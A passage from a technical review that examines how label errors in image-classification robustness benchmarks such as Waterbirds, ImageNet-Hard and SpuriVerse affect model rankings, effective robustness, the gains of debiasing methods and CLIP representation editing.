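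That still leaves a gap between 24% in the experiment and 10% in the released benchmark. For ImageNet-A, people selected clear photographs of single objects after the screen, which probably removed many of the wrong labels. Guo's version leaves out this step. Evidence from AdVQA, a set of image questions that people wrote to fool models, is consistent with this. After further annotators removed invalid questions, annotators disagreed badly about the answer to 10.5% of those that remained, compared with 19.2% in VQA v2, an ordinary set of the same kind.

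### Correct labels changed accuracy more than rankings

Guo rescored the ImageNet half of ImageNet-Hard in two ways. Lenient scoring, which accepts the original label as well as the classes ReImageNet's annotators found, raised the best model's accuracy from 62.5% to 70.5%. Strict scoring accepts only the classes the annotators found and leaves out the 697 images that contain no ImageNet class. Under strict scoring, the same model's accuracy rose from 64.3% to 65.3%, a change that could be due to chance.

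The strict result combines two larger changes that nearly cancel. Of the model's answers that had counted as errors, 26% became correct, while 13% of those that had counted as correct became errors because they named objects that aren't in the picture. On the 697 images with no ImageNet class, the model matched the recorded label 50.8% of the time. The annotators may have missed an object in some of these images, but the model has probably also learned some of the original labellers' habits. Lenient scoring can't correct for that because it never changes a correct answer to an error.

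Rankings moved much less. Kendall's tau between the original and corrected rankings of the 103 models was about 0.90, which means that roughly one pair of models in twenty switched order. Tau is the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so identical rankings give 1. Under strict scoring of the ImageNet half, tau was 0.93, and no model in the top ten moved by more than two places.

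These figures may be less reassuring than they look. The 103 models range from AlexNet, which gets 56.5% of ImageNet's validation images right, to models that get almost 89%, so the order of most pairs is hard to change. Debiasing methods often differ by only a point or two, so relabelling could change their order more easily.

Guo also checked whether a screened set stays hard once the bad images are removed. Of 5,735 validation images that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers get wrong, both relabellings confirm only 444 as correctly labelled images of a single object. The average accuracy of 36 other models was 22% on the full screened set, 44% on the confirmed images and 79% on the whole validation set. The confirmed images are difficult, but about half of the models' apparent errors came from wrong labels.

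### Correction can reverse a verdict on robustness

A model can do well on a hard test set just because it is a better classifier overall. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, therefore proposed *effective robustness*, which asks whether a model does better on the hard set than its ordinary accuracy predicts:

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_1(f))$$

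Here $f$ is the model, $\text{acc}_1$ is its accuracy on the standard test set, and $\text{acc}_2$ is its accuracy on the hard one. The function $\beta$ gives the expected accuracy on the hard set. Taori and colleagues obtain $\beta$ by fitting a line to the scores of ordinary models, after converting each accuracy $p$ to $\log(p/(1-p))$. If models with 80% standard accuracy typically get 60% on the hard set, a model that scores 80% and 65% has an effective robustness of +5 points.

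The measure assumes that the labels in both test sets are correct. Taori and colleagues state this assumption, and they chose test sets that people had reviewed. The assumption fails on the ImageNet half of ImageNet-Hard, where a perfect classifier would be marked wrong on about a third of the images.

Guo calculated effective robustness on ImageNet-Hard for 22 zero-shot image-text models such as CLIP, which classify an image by comparing it with the class names and were not trained on ImageNet's labels. Guo fitted the baseline trend line to 67 supervised classifiers, then refitted it after correcting the labels.

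| Part of ImageNet-Hard | Source of the corrections | Original answers | Corrected answers |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Whole benchmark | people and model judges | −3.7 | +2.1 |
| ImageNet half | people | −12.5 | −8.4 |
| Other sources | model judges | +6.5 | +14.7 |

Image-text models are less robust than their ordinary accuracy predicts when scored against the original labels, but more robust than predicted when scored against the corrected ones. On the half that people relabelled, however, on average they still fall well below the prediction. The reversal depends on the other half, where two AI models decided which labels were wrong and an image-text model helped propose the alternatives. These corrections may favour image-text models, and the same two AI models missed almost all the errors that the annotator found in ImageNet-A.

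A weighted average gives a rough idea of how much the result depends on the judges. If only the human corrections counted, the figure for the whole benchmark would be about −1.5. It would turn positive if about 40% of the gain on the other half were real. The reversal is therefore plausible but unproven, whereas the human corrections also support the finding that wrong labels made image-text models look less robust.

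Guo also kept the original labels for standard accuracy, which makes the corrected figures too favourable to image-text models. Volkov and colleagues found that correct labels raise the ImageNet accuracy of three such models by 2 to 3 points and that of four supervised-type classifiers by at most 1.2. A higher standard accuracy raises the accuracy expected of an image-text model on the hard set, so its effective robustness would fall, possibly by enough to cancel much of the +2.1.

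The model used to filter images also affects the results. Because CLIP was used to select the images for ImageNet-Hard, models similar to CLIP are at a disadvantage, and the CLIP model used as the filter ranks last of the 103. Taori and colleagues found a related effect on ImageNet-A, which was filtered with ResNet-50. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet scored close to chance on ImageNet-A, while above that level each extra point on ImageNet came with at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. A model may therefore get a negative score on a test set screened for a filter's failures only because it resembles the filter.

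### Which spurious correlation test sets depend on model failure?

WATERBIRD-EDIT is a failure-screened set that is known to contain wrong labels. Three others test for spurious cues in more varied images, and their builders checked different things.

| Test set | How models affected the selection | What people checked | Main remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-D | four models had to misclassify each image | whether the labelled object is in the image | borderline objects |
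| CounterAnimal | the authors looked for drops in CLIP's accuracy between backgrounds | image quality and ambiguous labels | other differences between the two halves |
| SpuriVerse | GPT-4o had to answer each question wrongly | whether a misleading cue explains the error | answer keys of the original questions |

ImageNet-D shows objects in unlikely settings, such as a bench in a swimming pool. Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2024) generated the images with Stable Diffusion and took each label from the prompt. They kept images that four models misclassified, and graduate students and 679 crowdworkers then checked them, with 91% agreement. This check should have removed most images in which Stable Diffusion failed to draw the object. But workers could also approve an image if the object could be *used* as the labelled one. A deep spoon might pass as a ladle, and a model that called it a spoon would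 be marked wrong. When Guo applied ImageNet-D's misclassification filter to ImageNet's own photographs, 41% of the images it kept were mislabelled. That figure doesn't apply to the finished benchmark, which uses generated images and had a human check.

Because of the screen, a low score on ImageNet-D also greatly exaggerates how often CLIP misclassifies images with unusual backgrounds. Before screening, CLIP classified 95.8% of these images correctly. On the images kept after screening, a smaller CLIP model that was not used in the selection got 20.6%.

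CounterAnimal uses real photographs of 45 kinds of animal from iNaturalist, a website where people record wildlife. One half shows the animals in common surroundings and the other in uncommon ones. According to *SwordBench* (2026), CounterAnimal's creators removed poor and ambiguous images by hand, and found that CLIP's accuracy dropped sharply on the uncommon half. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) argues that reliance on the background can't be the only cause of this gap. For example, animals in uncommon surroundings may also be smaller in the picture or partly hidden.

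Volkov and colleagues estimate that at least 293 of CounterAnimal's 13,334 labels (2.2%) are wrong. They took the images on which two strong models agree, counted how often the label differs from the models' answer, and subtracted the rate at which this happens on relabelled ImageNet photographs. The method assumes that the two models are as reliable on CounterAnimal as on ImageNet. If an unusual background misleads both models into the same mistake, the method counts it as a label error, so the true number could be lower than 293.

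SpuriVerse, introduced in *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), tests models on multiple-choice questions about images. Yang and colleagues started with 11,225 questions that GPT-4o got wrong on existing benchmarks. GPT-4o itself picked out 1,717 errors that a misleading cue might explain, and people accepted 194 of these. For each one, the researchers used an image generator to make ten new pictures with the cue and ten without it. They kept the 124 questions for which at least one of three models was at least 30 percentage points less accurate when the cue was present.

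That last test is weaker than it sounds, because 30 points is only three pictures out of ten. If a cue had no effect and each model had a 50% chance of getting any picture right, a given model would pass the test by chance about 13% of the time, and at least one of three independent models would pass about 35% of the time. Some of the 124 cues may therefore have little effect.

The curation steps don't include a separate check of the original answer keys. The prompt asking GPT-4o to explain each error assumed that the recorded answer was correct and that a spurious correlation caused the error. The people who reviewed the explanations saw the image and the recorded answer, so they probably caught obvious mistakes in the key but may have missed subtler ones. All 15 models that Yang and colleagues tested scored below random guessing on the 124 original questions. Either a strong misleading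 cue or a wrong key would produce that result.

The generated pictures are a better test because the image generator worked from a description that fits the recorded answer, and people checked the results. GPT-4o got 47.0% right on these, compared with 82.7% on ordinary questions from the same benchmarks. Wrong recorded answers are unlikely to explain a gap that large, though some of it is due to selecting questions that models found difficult.

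## Do the gains of debiasing methods survive cleaning?

GroupDRO still beats ordinary training (ERM) on a corrected copy of Waterbirds, but by less than in papers that used the original. The most direct test comes from *MaskTune*, a paper mainly about a debiasing method of the same name, which needs no group labels. The method starts with a trained ERM model and, for each training image, makes a heat map of how much each pixel influenced the model's prediction. It hides the pixels that score more than two standard deviations above the image's mean, then trains the model for one more epoch on the masked images so that it has to rely on other cues.

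The paper also reran ERM and GroupDRO on the corrected images, using a ResNet-50 for all three methods:

| Corrected Waterbirds | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| ERM | 80.8 ± 1.3 | 94.0 ± 0.2 |
| MaskTune | 86.4 ± 1.9 | 93.0 ± 0.7 |
| GroupDRO | 89.3 ± 3.1 | 94.4 ± 0.7 |

GroupDRO leads ERM by 8.5 points on the corrected data. On the original data, Sagawa and colleagues reported a lead of 16.9 points with default settings (76.9% against 60.0%) and 27.7 points after a wider search over settings (91.4% against 63.7%). MaskTune leads ERM by 5.6 points on the corrected data, but the results table has no MaskTune score on the original data, so how cleaning affects its gain is unknown.

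The lead of 8.5 points is also imprecise. If the ± figures are standard deviations over three training runs, the 95% interval for the lead runs from about 2 to 15 points. The 2.9-point gap between GroupDRO and MaskTune could easily be due to chance.

*MaskTune* compares its worst-group accuracy of 80.8% for ERM with the 60% from Sagawa and colleagues, and attributes the increase to the corrections to species labels and to images with extra birds. If that is right, cleaning removed about half of ERM's errors on the worst group. But the two scores come from training runs in different papers, and training choices alone can change ERM's score by almost as much.

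### How much ERM's score varies without any cleaning

Sagawa and colleagues got 60.0% by training a ResNet-50 until it fitted the training data perfectly, with the usual penalty on large parameters. They tuned only the learning rate. The table compares this score with other ERM scores for the same architecture on uncorrected Waterbirds.

| Source | ERM | GroupDRO | Lead |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sagawa and colleagues, stopped early | 6.7 | 86.0 | 79.3 |
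| Sagawa and colleagues, strong penalty | 21.3 | 84.6 | 63.3 |
| Sagawa and colleagues, default settings | 60.0 | 76.9 | 16.9 |
| Sagawa and colleagues, wider search | 63.7 | 91.4 | 27.7 |
| Oh and colleagues | 68.7 | – | – |
| Ghaznavi and colleagues | 71.3 | – | – |
| Liu and colleagues | 72.6 | 91.4 | 18.8 |
| Kirichenko and colleagues | 74.9 | 91.4 | 16.5 |
| Chakraborty and colleagues | 76.8 | 91.4 | 14.6 |

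The two lowest ERM scores come from settings that suit GroupDRO but badly hurt ERM, so they are unsuitable as baselines. Even without them, ERM ranges from 60.0% to 76.8%. This 16.8-point spread is about 80% as large as the 20.8-point rise that *MaskTune* attributes to cleaning.

Some of the spread comes from how researchers choose settings. Using the same labels throughout, Liu and colleagues compared choosing settings by average validation accuracy with choosing them by worst-group validation accuracy. Choosing by worst-group accuracy raised Learning from Failure, which gives extra weight to examples that a deliberately biased model finds hard, from 44.1% to 78.0%. It raised CVaR DRO, which trains on the fraction of examples with the highest loss, from 62.0% to 75.9%.

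Researchers also don't always use the same Waterbirds images. *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data* (2023) rebuilt the dataset from the published procedure, which may give slightly different images. The copy's listed sizes differ from the original's by only one validation image (1,200 instead of 1,199), so a reader could easily mistake one for the other.

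The last three leads in the table also seem to compare a new ERM score with an old GroupDRO score. The GroupDRO scores of Liu and colleagues match those of Sagawa and colleagues to the decimal on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI, so they are probably copies. Researchers who reran GroupDRO on Waterbirds got lower scores, 83.9% for Roburin and colleagues and 90.6% for Jo and colleagues. *MaskTune*, by contrast, ran both methods itself.

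Papers also copy ERM scores from earlier work, and a low score that is reused for years makes every later method look better. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) reports 92.2% on Waterbirds for its own method and 72.6% for ERM. Its ERM scores match those of Liu and colleagues (2021) on all four standard datasets, for both worst-group and average accuracy. The apparent gain on Waterbirds is 19.6 points, but it would be 15.4 points against the ERM score of Chakraborty and colleagues.

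The *MaskTune* comparison may have the same bias in a milder form. Its results table lists GroupDRO, but not ERM, as using group labels in validation. Choosing ERM's settings with those labels might have raised its score above 80.8% and narrowed GroupDRO's lead.

The average accuracies don't help to separate the effect of cleaning from that of tuning. In the wider search by Sagawa and colleagues, ERM had a higher average than GroupDRO (97.0% against 93.5%), but on the corrected data GroupDRO is slightly ahead. *MaskTune* may have taken a plain average over the test images, which gives the minority groups half of the weight instead of 5%, and in that case the two papers' averages aren't comparable.

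### What wrong test labels could do to the lead

By the estimate given earlier, about 45 of the 642 test images recorded as waterbirds on land show towhees, meadowlarks or pewees, which are landbirds. A model's answers on these images can change GroupDRO's lead in either direction. For that group, the measured lead is

$$m_D - m_E = (1-t)(a_D - a_E) + t\,(r_D - r_E)$$

Here $D$ is GroupDRO, $E$ is ERM, $a$ is the accuracy on real waterbirds, and $t$ is the mislabelled share, about 7%. The new term $r$ is the share of mislabelled landbirds that a model classifies as waterbirds, which counts as correct on the test.

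Suppose GroupDRO's real lead over ERM is 8.5 points. If both models give the mislabelled birds the wrong label equally often, the measured lead shrinks to 7.9 points. If GroupDRO classifies all of the mislabelled birds as waterbirds and ERM classifies none of them that way, the measured lead grows to 14.9 points. Wrong test labels could therefore explain much of the gap between 8.5 points and the 16.9-point lead found with default settings, but not the 27.7-point lead found after the wider search.

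GroupDRO probably gets some credit for wrong answers. A model that classified every bird correctly would score about 93% on the waterbirds-on-land group, because the remaining images are mislabeled. GroupDRO scores at least 91.4%. To reach that score without repeating any wrong label, it would need to classify 98% of the real waterbirds in the group correctly. DFR, which scores 92.9%, would need to classify practically all of them correctly. It is more likely that both models learned from the training set to classify towhees as waterbirds.

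ERM is more likely to call a towhee on land a landbird because it relies more on the background. That answer is correct, but the original test counts it as an error because towhees are mislabeled as waterbirds. A debiased model, which relies less on the background, can instead follow the wrong label and answer "waterbird", which the test counts as correct.

By the same arithmetic, correcting the test labels could account for almost all of ERM's rise. Kirichenko and colleagues' ERM model scored 74.9% on waterbirds on land in the original test set. If it classified every mislabelled bird on land as a landbird, correcting the labels alone would raise that score to 80.5%, close to the 80.8% that *MaskTune* reports for ERM. The match may be a coincidence, since nobody has published the model's predictions for those images.

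### What wrong training labels could do to it

*MaskTune* cleaned the training and test data together, so its ERM model also learned from better labels. In the original training set, about 27% of the images that show a landbird on water are labeled "waterbird". Images of landbirds on water should teach a model to ignore the background, but these errors make their labels contradictory.

Cleaning removes the contradictions and also adds counterexamples to the background cue. Correcting the 72 or so wrong labels lowers the share of training birds on a matching background from 95.0% to about 93.7%. Ghaznavi and colleagues measured how much this share matters by building versions of Waterbirds with different values:

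| Birds on matching background | 70% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% | 100% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ERM | 84.4 | 83.4 | 76.4 | 71.3 | 48.7 | 30.3 |
| DFR | 91.6 | 87.3 | 88.4 | 88.8 | 83.8 | 83.3 |

Lowering the share from 95% to 90% raised ERM's worst-group accuracy by about 5 points, so lowering it by 1.3 points should raise accuracy by little more than 1 point. The extra counterexamples alone therefore explain little of the rise to 80.8%. The gain from a debiasing method also varies with the share. In the table, DFR leads ERM by 7 points at one end and by 53 at the other. Cleaning that changes the mix of groups therefore changes the benchmark's difficulty as well as the accuracy of its labels.

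The contradictory labels could matter more than the counts suggest. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, analyses a simplified linear classifier that weighs each cue by how often it agrees with the recorded label. Suppose the bird is always recognisable and a random share $\delta$ of the labels are wrong. The odds that the bird agrees with its label are then $(1-\delta)/\delta$. For a waterbird on land, this evidence has to outweigh the background, which agrees with the label at odds of 19 to 1, and the fact that landbirds are about 3.3 times as common in training. With these Waterbirds figures, Alavi's condition for a correct answer becomes

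$$\frac{1-\delta}{\delta} > 19 \times 3.3 \approx 63, \qquad \text{so} \quad \delta < 1.6\%$$

The known species errors affect about 1.5% of the training images, just under this limit. The comparison is only suggestive, because the real errors aren't random. They are all landbirds labelled as waterbirds, so they weaken the evidence for landbirds on water, but a bird that looks like a duck is still nearly always labelled a waterbird.

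Alavi also tested the effect on real photographs with two spurious cues, the background and a watermark. The model trained on images with randomised backgrounds, so the watermark was the only useful cue besides the bird. The model's worst-group accuracy was 93.4%. Alavi then mislabelled 5% of the training images by replacing the bird with one of the other class and keeping the old label. Worst-group accuracy fell to 63.4%, because the model relies more on other cues that predict the labels when the labels contradict the birds.

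These wrong labels were more common and more evenly spread than those in Waterbirds. Even so, the result makes it plausible that cleaning the training set improved the ERM model itself. In that case, bad labels caused part of the published "reliance on backgrounds", and GroupDRO was partly compensating for them.

### A rebuilt Waterbirds gives larger gains

That experiment uses photographs from Waterbirds-2S, which Alavi built from CUB birds and Places scenes with corrected species matching. Waterbirds make up 21% of the dataset, compared with 23% of the original training set, which is consistent with three species having been removed from the waterbird list. The background matches the bird in 95% of the training images, and a semi-transparent watermark matches the label in 90%.

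Alavi trained the same methods on Waterbirds-2S with five seeds and on standard Waterbirds with three. PEEL, Alavi's own method, trains on copies of the images with the background randomly replaced or the watermark randomly switched on or off.

| Worst-group accuracy | Standard Waterbirds | Waterbirds-2S |
|---|---:|---:|
| ERM | 74.1 ± 1.4 | 66.5 ± 1.3 |
| JTT | 80.6 ± 0.8 | 83.1 ± 3.8 |
| GroupDRO | 86.3 ± 1.4 | 85.6 ± 1.4 |
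| DFR | 92.2 ± 0.2 | 89.6 ± 0.6 |
| PEEL | 94.0 ± 0.4 | 98.2 ± 0.1 |

With correct species labels, all four debiasing methods keep the same ranking, and their leads over ERM grow. GroupDRO's lead rises from 12.2 to 19.1 points and DFR's from 18.1 to 23.1.

However, this isn't a before-and-after test of cleaning. The watermark gives ERM a second cue, which lowers its score and leaves more room for improvement. The images are also new, and Alavi defines the groups differently, by whether the background and the watermark agree with the label, so each group contains both kinds of bird. Since about four in five birds are landbirds, a model can score well on a group even if it does badly on the group's waterbirds.

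When Alavi randomised only the watermark in training on the same dataset, which left the background as the one spurious cue, worst-group accuracy was 85.8%. Randomising the background as well raised it to 98.2%. Reliance on backgrounds therefore lowered worst-group accuracy by about 12 points, even though the species labels were correct.

The experiment also supports the idea behind DFR, that an ERM model has already learned to recognise birds. Alavi retrained only the last layer of the ERM network on edited images, which raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 95.7%. Most of what the classifier needed was therefore already in the network, but the network had been pretrained on ImageNet. Another of Alavi's experiments used a network trained from scratch on small pictures of cats and dogs with four artificial cues. There, retraining only the last layer gave 19.0%, while retraining the whole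 network gave 71.3%.

### Real gains, uncertain size

The gains are unlikely to come only from faulty labels. GroupDRO leads on the corrected copy, where the known species errors can't explain its advantage. MaskTune, which uses no group labels, also beats ERM there. On Waterbirds-2S, several methods that work in different ways improve on ERM by 17 points or more. ERM models also change their predictions when the background of an image changes but the bird stays the same, and correcting species labels doesn't fix this.

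GroupDRO's smaller lead in percentage points may also exaggerate how much of its benefit cleaning removed. On the corrected copy, GroupDRO cuts ERM's worst-group error by 44%, from 19.2% to 10.7%. The cut is about the same in the default-settings comparison of Sagawa and colleagues, at 42%, from 40.0% to 23.1%. In their wider search, however, it is 76%, so whether cleaning appears to have reduced the gain again depends on which comparison is used.

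*Facing the Hard Problems in FGVC* (2020) created CUB++, the corrected version of the bird photographs, and used it to test methods for telling similar species apart. Correct labels raised every method's accuracy by 2–3%, so the differences between methods stayed about the same. This is only a hint about debiasing methods, because the methods tested weren't designed to reduce reliance on a spurious cue and their scores were averages over the whole test set.

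There is also strong evidence that papers overstate the size of the gains. The 8.5-point lead is smaller than any lead on the original data in the table of ERM baselines. Papers keep reusing old ERM scores as baselines, and the original test rewards models that repeat its wrong species labels. Methods with overstated gains can still be useful. GroupDRO should still do better than ERM on birds with unusual backgrounds, but 28 points is a poor estimate of its lead. A lead of about 10 points over a well-tuned ERM model seems more plausible on clean Waterbirds, though this estimate rests mostly on one rerun with wide error bars.

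None of these results shows how cleaning would affect gains on the other standard datasets. *MaskTune* also reports a worst-group accuracy of 78.0% on CelebA, compared with 47.2% for ERM, but it used the original hair-colour labels. The wrong and disputed labels fall in a test group of only 180 blond men, so cleaning could have a larger effect than on Waterbirds, and the direction of that effect is harder to predict.

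### Four combinations of training and test labels

To distinguish the effects of errors in the training labels from those of errors in the test labels, researchers would train each method separately on the original and corrected labels, then score each trained model against both versions of the test labels. This would give four results per method.

| Training labels | Test labels | What the cell isolates |
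|---|---|---|
| original | original | the published gain, measured again with equal tuning |
| original | corrected | the effect of the test labels, because the models are the same as in the cell above |
| corrected | original | how the faulty test marks a model that learned the right labels |
| corrected | corrected | the gain on clean data; compared with original training and corrected testing, the effect of the training labels |

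If GroupDRO's lead drops when the same models are scored against corrected test labels, the original labels were counting some of its wrong answers as correct. If the lead holds there but drops when the training labels are corrected as well, GroupDRO was partly compensating for bad training data. If the lead stays the same across all four combinations of original or corrected training and test labels, the difference between *MaskTune* and earlier papers must come from tuning or other details of training.

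The third cell, where a model is trained on corrected labels and evaluated on the original test set, directly tests the claim that models learn the wrong species labels. Such a model should classify a towhee on land as a landbird, which counts as an error under the original labels. If it scores lower on the original test set's waterbirds on land than a model trained on the faulty labels, the original test has been giving models credit for reproducing the label errors.

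A few details could spoil the comparison:

- The validation labels should match the training labels, because researchers use them to choose settings and DFR also fits its last layer on them.
- All four cells need the same images. *MaskTune* removed the images with extra birds as well as correcting labels, so researchers should first correct the labels alone and test the removals separately.
- An extra run on the corrected training data should drop about 68 landbirds on water, the number that correction adds. It would show whether cleaner labels or more counterexamples helped.

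Every method also needs the same amount of tuning. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021) is a useful example. It ran ERM, JTT, GroupDRO and four simple data-balancing methods in one code base. It tried random combinations of settings, ran each combination five times, and chose among them by worst-group validation accuracy for every method, including ERM. This avoids the most common unfair comparison, in which a carefully tuned new method is compared with a baseline number taken from an old paper.

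Five runs may be too few for the final scores. If scores vary between runs as much as the ± figures in *MaskTune* suggest, an experiment would need about eight seeds per cell to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point change in GroupDRO's lead.

The comparison would take little compute, because its four cells need only two training sets. Each model's predictions can be scored against both sets of test labels, and anyone who kept an old model's predictions could do that scoring today. One of Alavi's training runs on Waterbirds took about 0.18 GPU-hours. At that rate, testing ERM, GroupDRO and DFR with 20 settings each, five seeds and both training sets would take about 110 GPU-hours, or less than five days on one GPU.

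## Do the gains of representation editing survive cleaning?

Editing a vision model's representations still makes it rely less on backgrounds when the Waterbirds background scenes contain no stray birds. The size of the gain on clean data is uncertain, because papers using the original images chose their edits differently from papers using the cleaner ones. Representation editing changes a trained model's internal activations to suppress a concept, usually without further training. The model therefore doesn't learn wrong labels from the edit, but researchers may use those labels to choose the edit and do use them to score it.

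### Three kinds of edit

Most of these experiments use CLIP, which can classify birds without training on Waterbirds because it compares each image's vector with the vectors of the class names.

One kind of edit, mean-ablation, sets chosen parts of the network to their average output. CLIP's final image vector is a sum of contributions from many components, including attention heads, which gather information from different parts of the image. Let $c_i(x)$ be the contribution of component $i$ for image $x$, and let $u$ be the vector for "waterbird" minus the vector for "landbird". CLIP answers "waterbird" when the score $s(x) = \sum_i \langle c_i(x), u \rangle$ is positive. If $A$ is the set of components to switch off and $\bar{c}_i$ is a component's average contribution over many images, the score becomes

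$$s'(x) = s(x) - \sum_{i \in A} \langle c_i(x) - \bar{c}_i,\, u \rangle$$

If the components in $A$ respond to scenery, they now contribute the same amount for a forest as for a lake. The averages still add a fixed amount to every score, so averages over mostly lake photographs would push every image towards "waterbird".

Another kind of edit uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation $x$ as a sum of a few directions picked from a very large set:

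$$x = b + \sum_j f_j(x)\, n_j + \varepsilon(x)$$

Each direction $n_j$ is a *feature*, $f_j(x)$ is how strongly it is active, $b$ is a constant, and $\varepsilon(x)$ is the part the autoencoder does not capture. Researchers look for features that respond to the spurious attribute, subtract their terms $f_j(x)\,n_j$ from the activation, and run the rest of the model on the result.

LEACE, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, erases a direction instead. For an attribute with two values, let $\delta$ be the difference between the mean activations of the two groups, $\mu$ the overall mean and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix of the activations. The edit is

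$$x' = x - \frac{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}\delta}\;\delta$$

After the edit, both groups have the same mean activation, and a linear classifier trained on the edited activations can predict the attribute no better than one that ignores them. A nonlinear classifier may still be able to predict it.

### Location heads in CLIP on the original Waterbirds

In *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023) applied mean-ablation to three sizes of CLIP. They found that the last four attention layers have most of the direct influence on the image vector. For each head in those layers, a program searched 3,498 short image descriptions, generated with ChatGPT, for the ones that best explained how the head's output varies. One head's list began with "Photo captured in the Arizona desert". The researchers read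 the lists, marked the heads that dealt with places, and replaced each marked head's output with its mean. This procedure uses no Waterbirds labels, so the choice of heads can't have been fitted to the dataset's label errors.

As a control, they switched off ten random heads, repeated this five times and reported the best result.

Worst-group accuracy doesn't separate a model's reliance on the background from a general preference for one class. The four group accuracies allow a separate measure of each. Let $A_{ww}$ and $A_{wl}$ be the accuracy on waterbirds on water and on land, and $A_{ll}$ and $A_{lw}$ the accuracy on landbirds on land and on water. The *background gap* is

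$$G = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(A_{ww} - A_{wl}) + (A_{ll} - A_{lw})\right]$$

The *gap* is the average loss of accuracy when a bird moves to the other background. The *class shift* is the change in the share of "waterbird" answers, averaged over the four groups. Reducing only the reliance on background lowers the gap without causing a class shift.

| CLIP model | Worst group, no edit | Best of five random edits | Location heads off | Background gap | Shift towards "waterbird" |
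|---|---:|---:|---:|---|---:|
| ViT-B/16 | 45.6 | 52.3 | 57.5 | 36.6 → 17.9 | +0.6 |
| ViT-L/14 | 47.7 | 57.7 | 72.9 | 37.0 → 18.2 | −3.7 |
| ViT-H/14 | 37.2 | 37.0 | 43.3 | 29.0 → 14.6 | −5.0 |

The edit roughly halved the background gap in all three models, but the gains in worst-group accuracy range from 6 to 25 points. Shifts in predictions towards one class explain part of the difference. The worst group for ViT-L is landbirds on water, so a shift towards "landbird" raised its worst-group accuracy. For ViT-H it is waterbirds on land, so a similar shift limited the gain.

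Surprisingly, the best random edit on ViT-B achieved more than half of the gain from switching off the location heads. Random heads probably don't specialise in scenery, but replacing any ten heads with constants can bias the model towards one class, and picking the best of five trials favours edits where that bias happens to help. The control would be more informative if it included the background gap for each random edit.

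Wrong species labels barely affect the background gap, which compares how often the model answers "waterbird" on the two backgrounds, whether or not that answer is correct. In the test set, a towhee labelled as a waterbird is about as likely to appear on land as on water. The known species errors therefore can't explain why the gap fell.

Stray birds in the background photographs are a more serious problem, because the benchmark counts their influence as reliance on the background. They probably have the most effect on landbirds on water, the worst group for the two smaller models.

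### Results without stray birds

In *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*, Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024) removed this fault by regenerating Waterbirds with the published procedure but discarding background photographs that contained birds. They also extended the method to models without a text encoder by learning linear maps from each component's output to CLIP's vector space.

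Their program scored each component by how closely its output tracked the whole model's response to place words such as "sea", "forest" and "marsh". For each model, they picked the ten components most associated with location but not with birds, and replaced each component's output with its mean over the Waterbirds images.

| Model | Worst group | Background gap | Shift towards "waterbird" |
|---|---|---|---:|
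| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 50.7 → 74.4 | 41.4 → 9.1 | +0.4 |
| DeiT | 73.3 → 81.5 | 22.8 → 12.5 | −0.5 |
| DINO | 80.0 → 91.1 | 16.8 → 2.3 | −0.4 |
| DINOv2 | 96.7 → 97.8 | 2.8 → 1.4 | +0.1 |
| Swin | 83.4 → 87.1 | 12.8 → 9.5 | +0.2 |
| MaxViT | 77.7 → 81.4 | 17.8 → 12.9 | −1.1 |

All six models improved, and the class balance barely changed in any of them. This is good evidence that editing reduces reliance on the scenery itself, not just on stray birds.

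The sizes of the gains are harder to interpret. DINOv2 barely relied on the background to begin with. Its accuracy on waterbirds on land rose from 96.7% to 98.1%, a difference of nine images if the groups are as large as in the original test set. Swin and MaxViT may have gained little because ten components are a small share of the 134 in Swin and the 156 in MaxViT, compared with 65 each in DeiT and DINO. The paper has no error bars for this experiment and no control that uses randomly chosen components.

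Neither paper ran the same edit on both versions of the dataset. The closest comparison is CLIP ViT-B/16, which appears in both papers. Its worst-group accuracy rose by 11.9 points on the original images and by 23.7 on the cleaner, regenerated ones. But Gandelsman and colleagues chose heads by hand, while Balasubramanian and colleagues ranked components with a program, and the better selection method could account for the whole difference.

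The unedited scores don't isolate the effect of cleaning either. Accuracy on landbirds on water rose from 45.6% on the original images to 53.4% on the regenerated ones, as one would expect after removing waterbirds from the scenes. But accuracy on waterbirds on land fell from 63.5% to 50.7%. Removing stray birds wouldn't obviously cause that drop, so the prompts or the new pairs of birds and scenes may also have mattered.

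The paper's claim that discarding these backgrounds eliminates label noise is too strong. The paper mentions no correction of species labels, and the original procedure would reintroduce the known species errors. With those errors, a model that recognised every bird would score about 93% on waterbirds on land, but DINOv2 scored 96.7% even before the edit. Either the regenerated copy lacks most of the errors, or a classifier on top of DINOv2 learned them from the training images. Both explanations remain possible because the paper calls the experiment zero-shot but doesn't explain how models without a text encoder choose between the two classes.

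### Sparse autoencoder gains of a few images

In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) tested feature removal on CLIP ViT-B/32, with up to 49,152 features to choose from at each layer. They reversed the usual CelebA task, so the model had to recognise gender and blond hair was the spurious attribute.

Their method compares each feature's average activation on training images with and without the spurious attribute, and switches off every feature for which the difference exceeds a threshold. They chose the threshold on validation data under two conditions. Under the *strict* condition, they sought the best overall and worst-group accuracy together. Under the *relaxed* condition, they prioritized worst-group accuracy and let accuracy in the other groups fall by up to 4%.

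The table gives the highest worst-group accuracy, in per cent, over all layers and autoencoders in the paper's appendix.

| | CelebA, strict | CelebA, relaxed | Waterbirds, strict | Waterbirds, relaxed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No edit | 77.8 | 77.8 | 22.4 | 22.4 |
| Chosen autoencoder features off | 81.1 | 86.7 | 24.6 | 36.6 |
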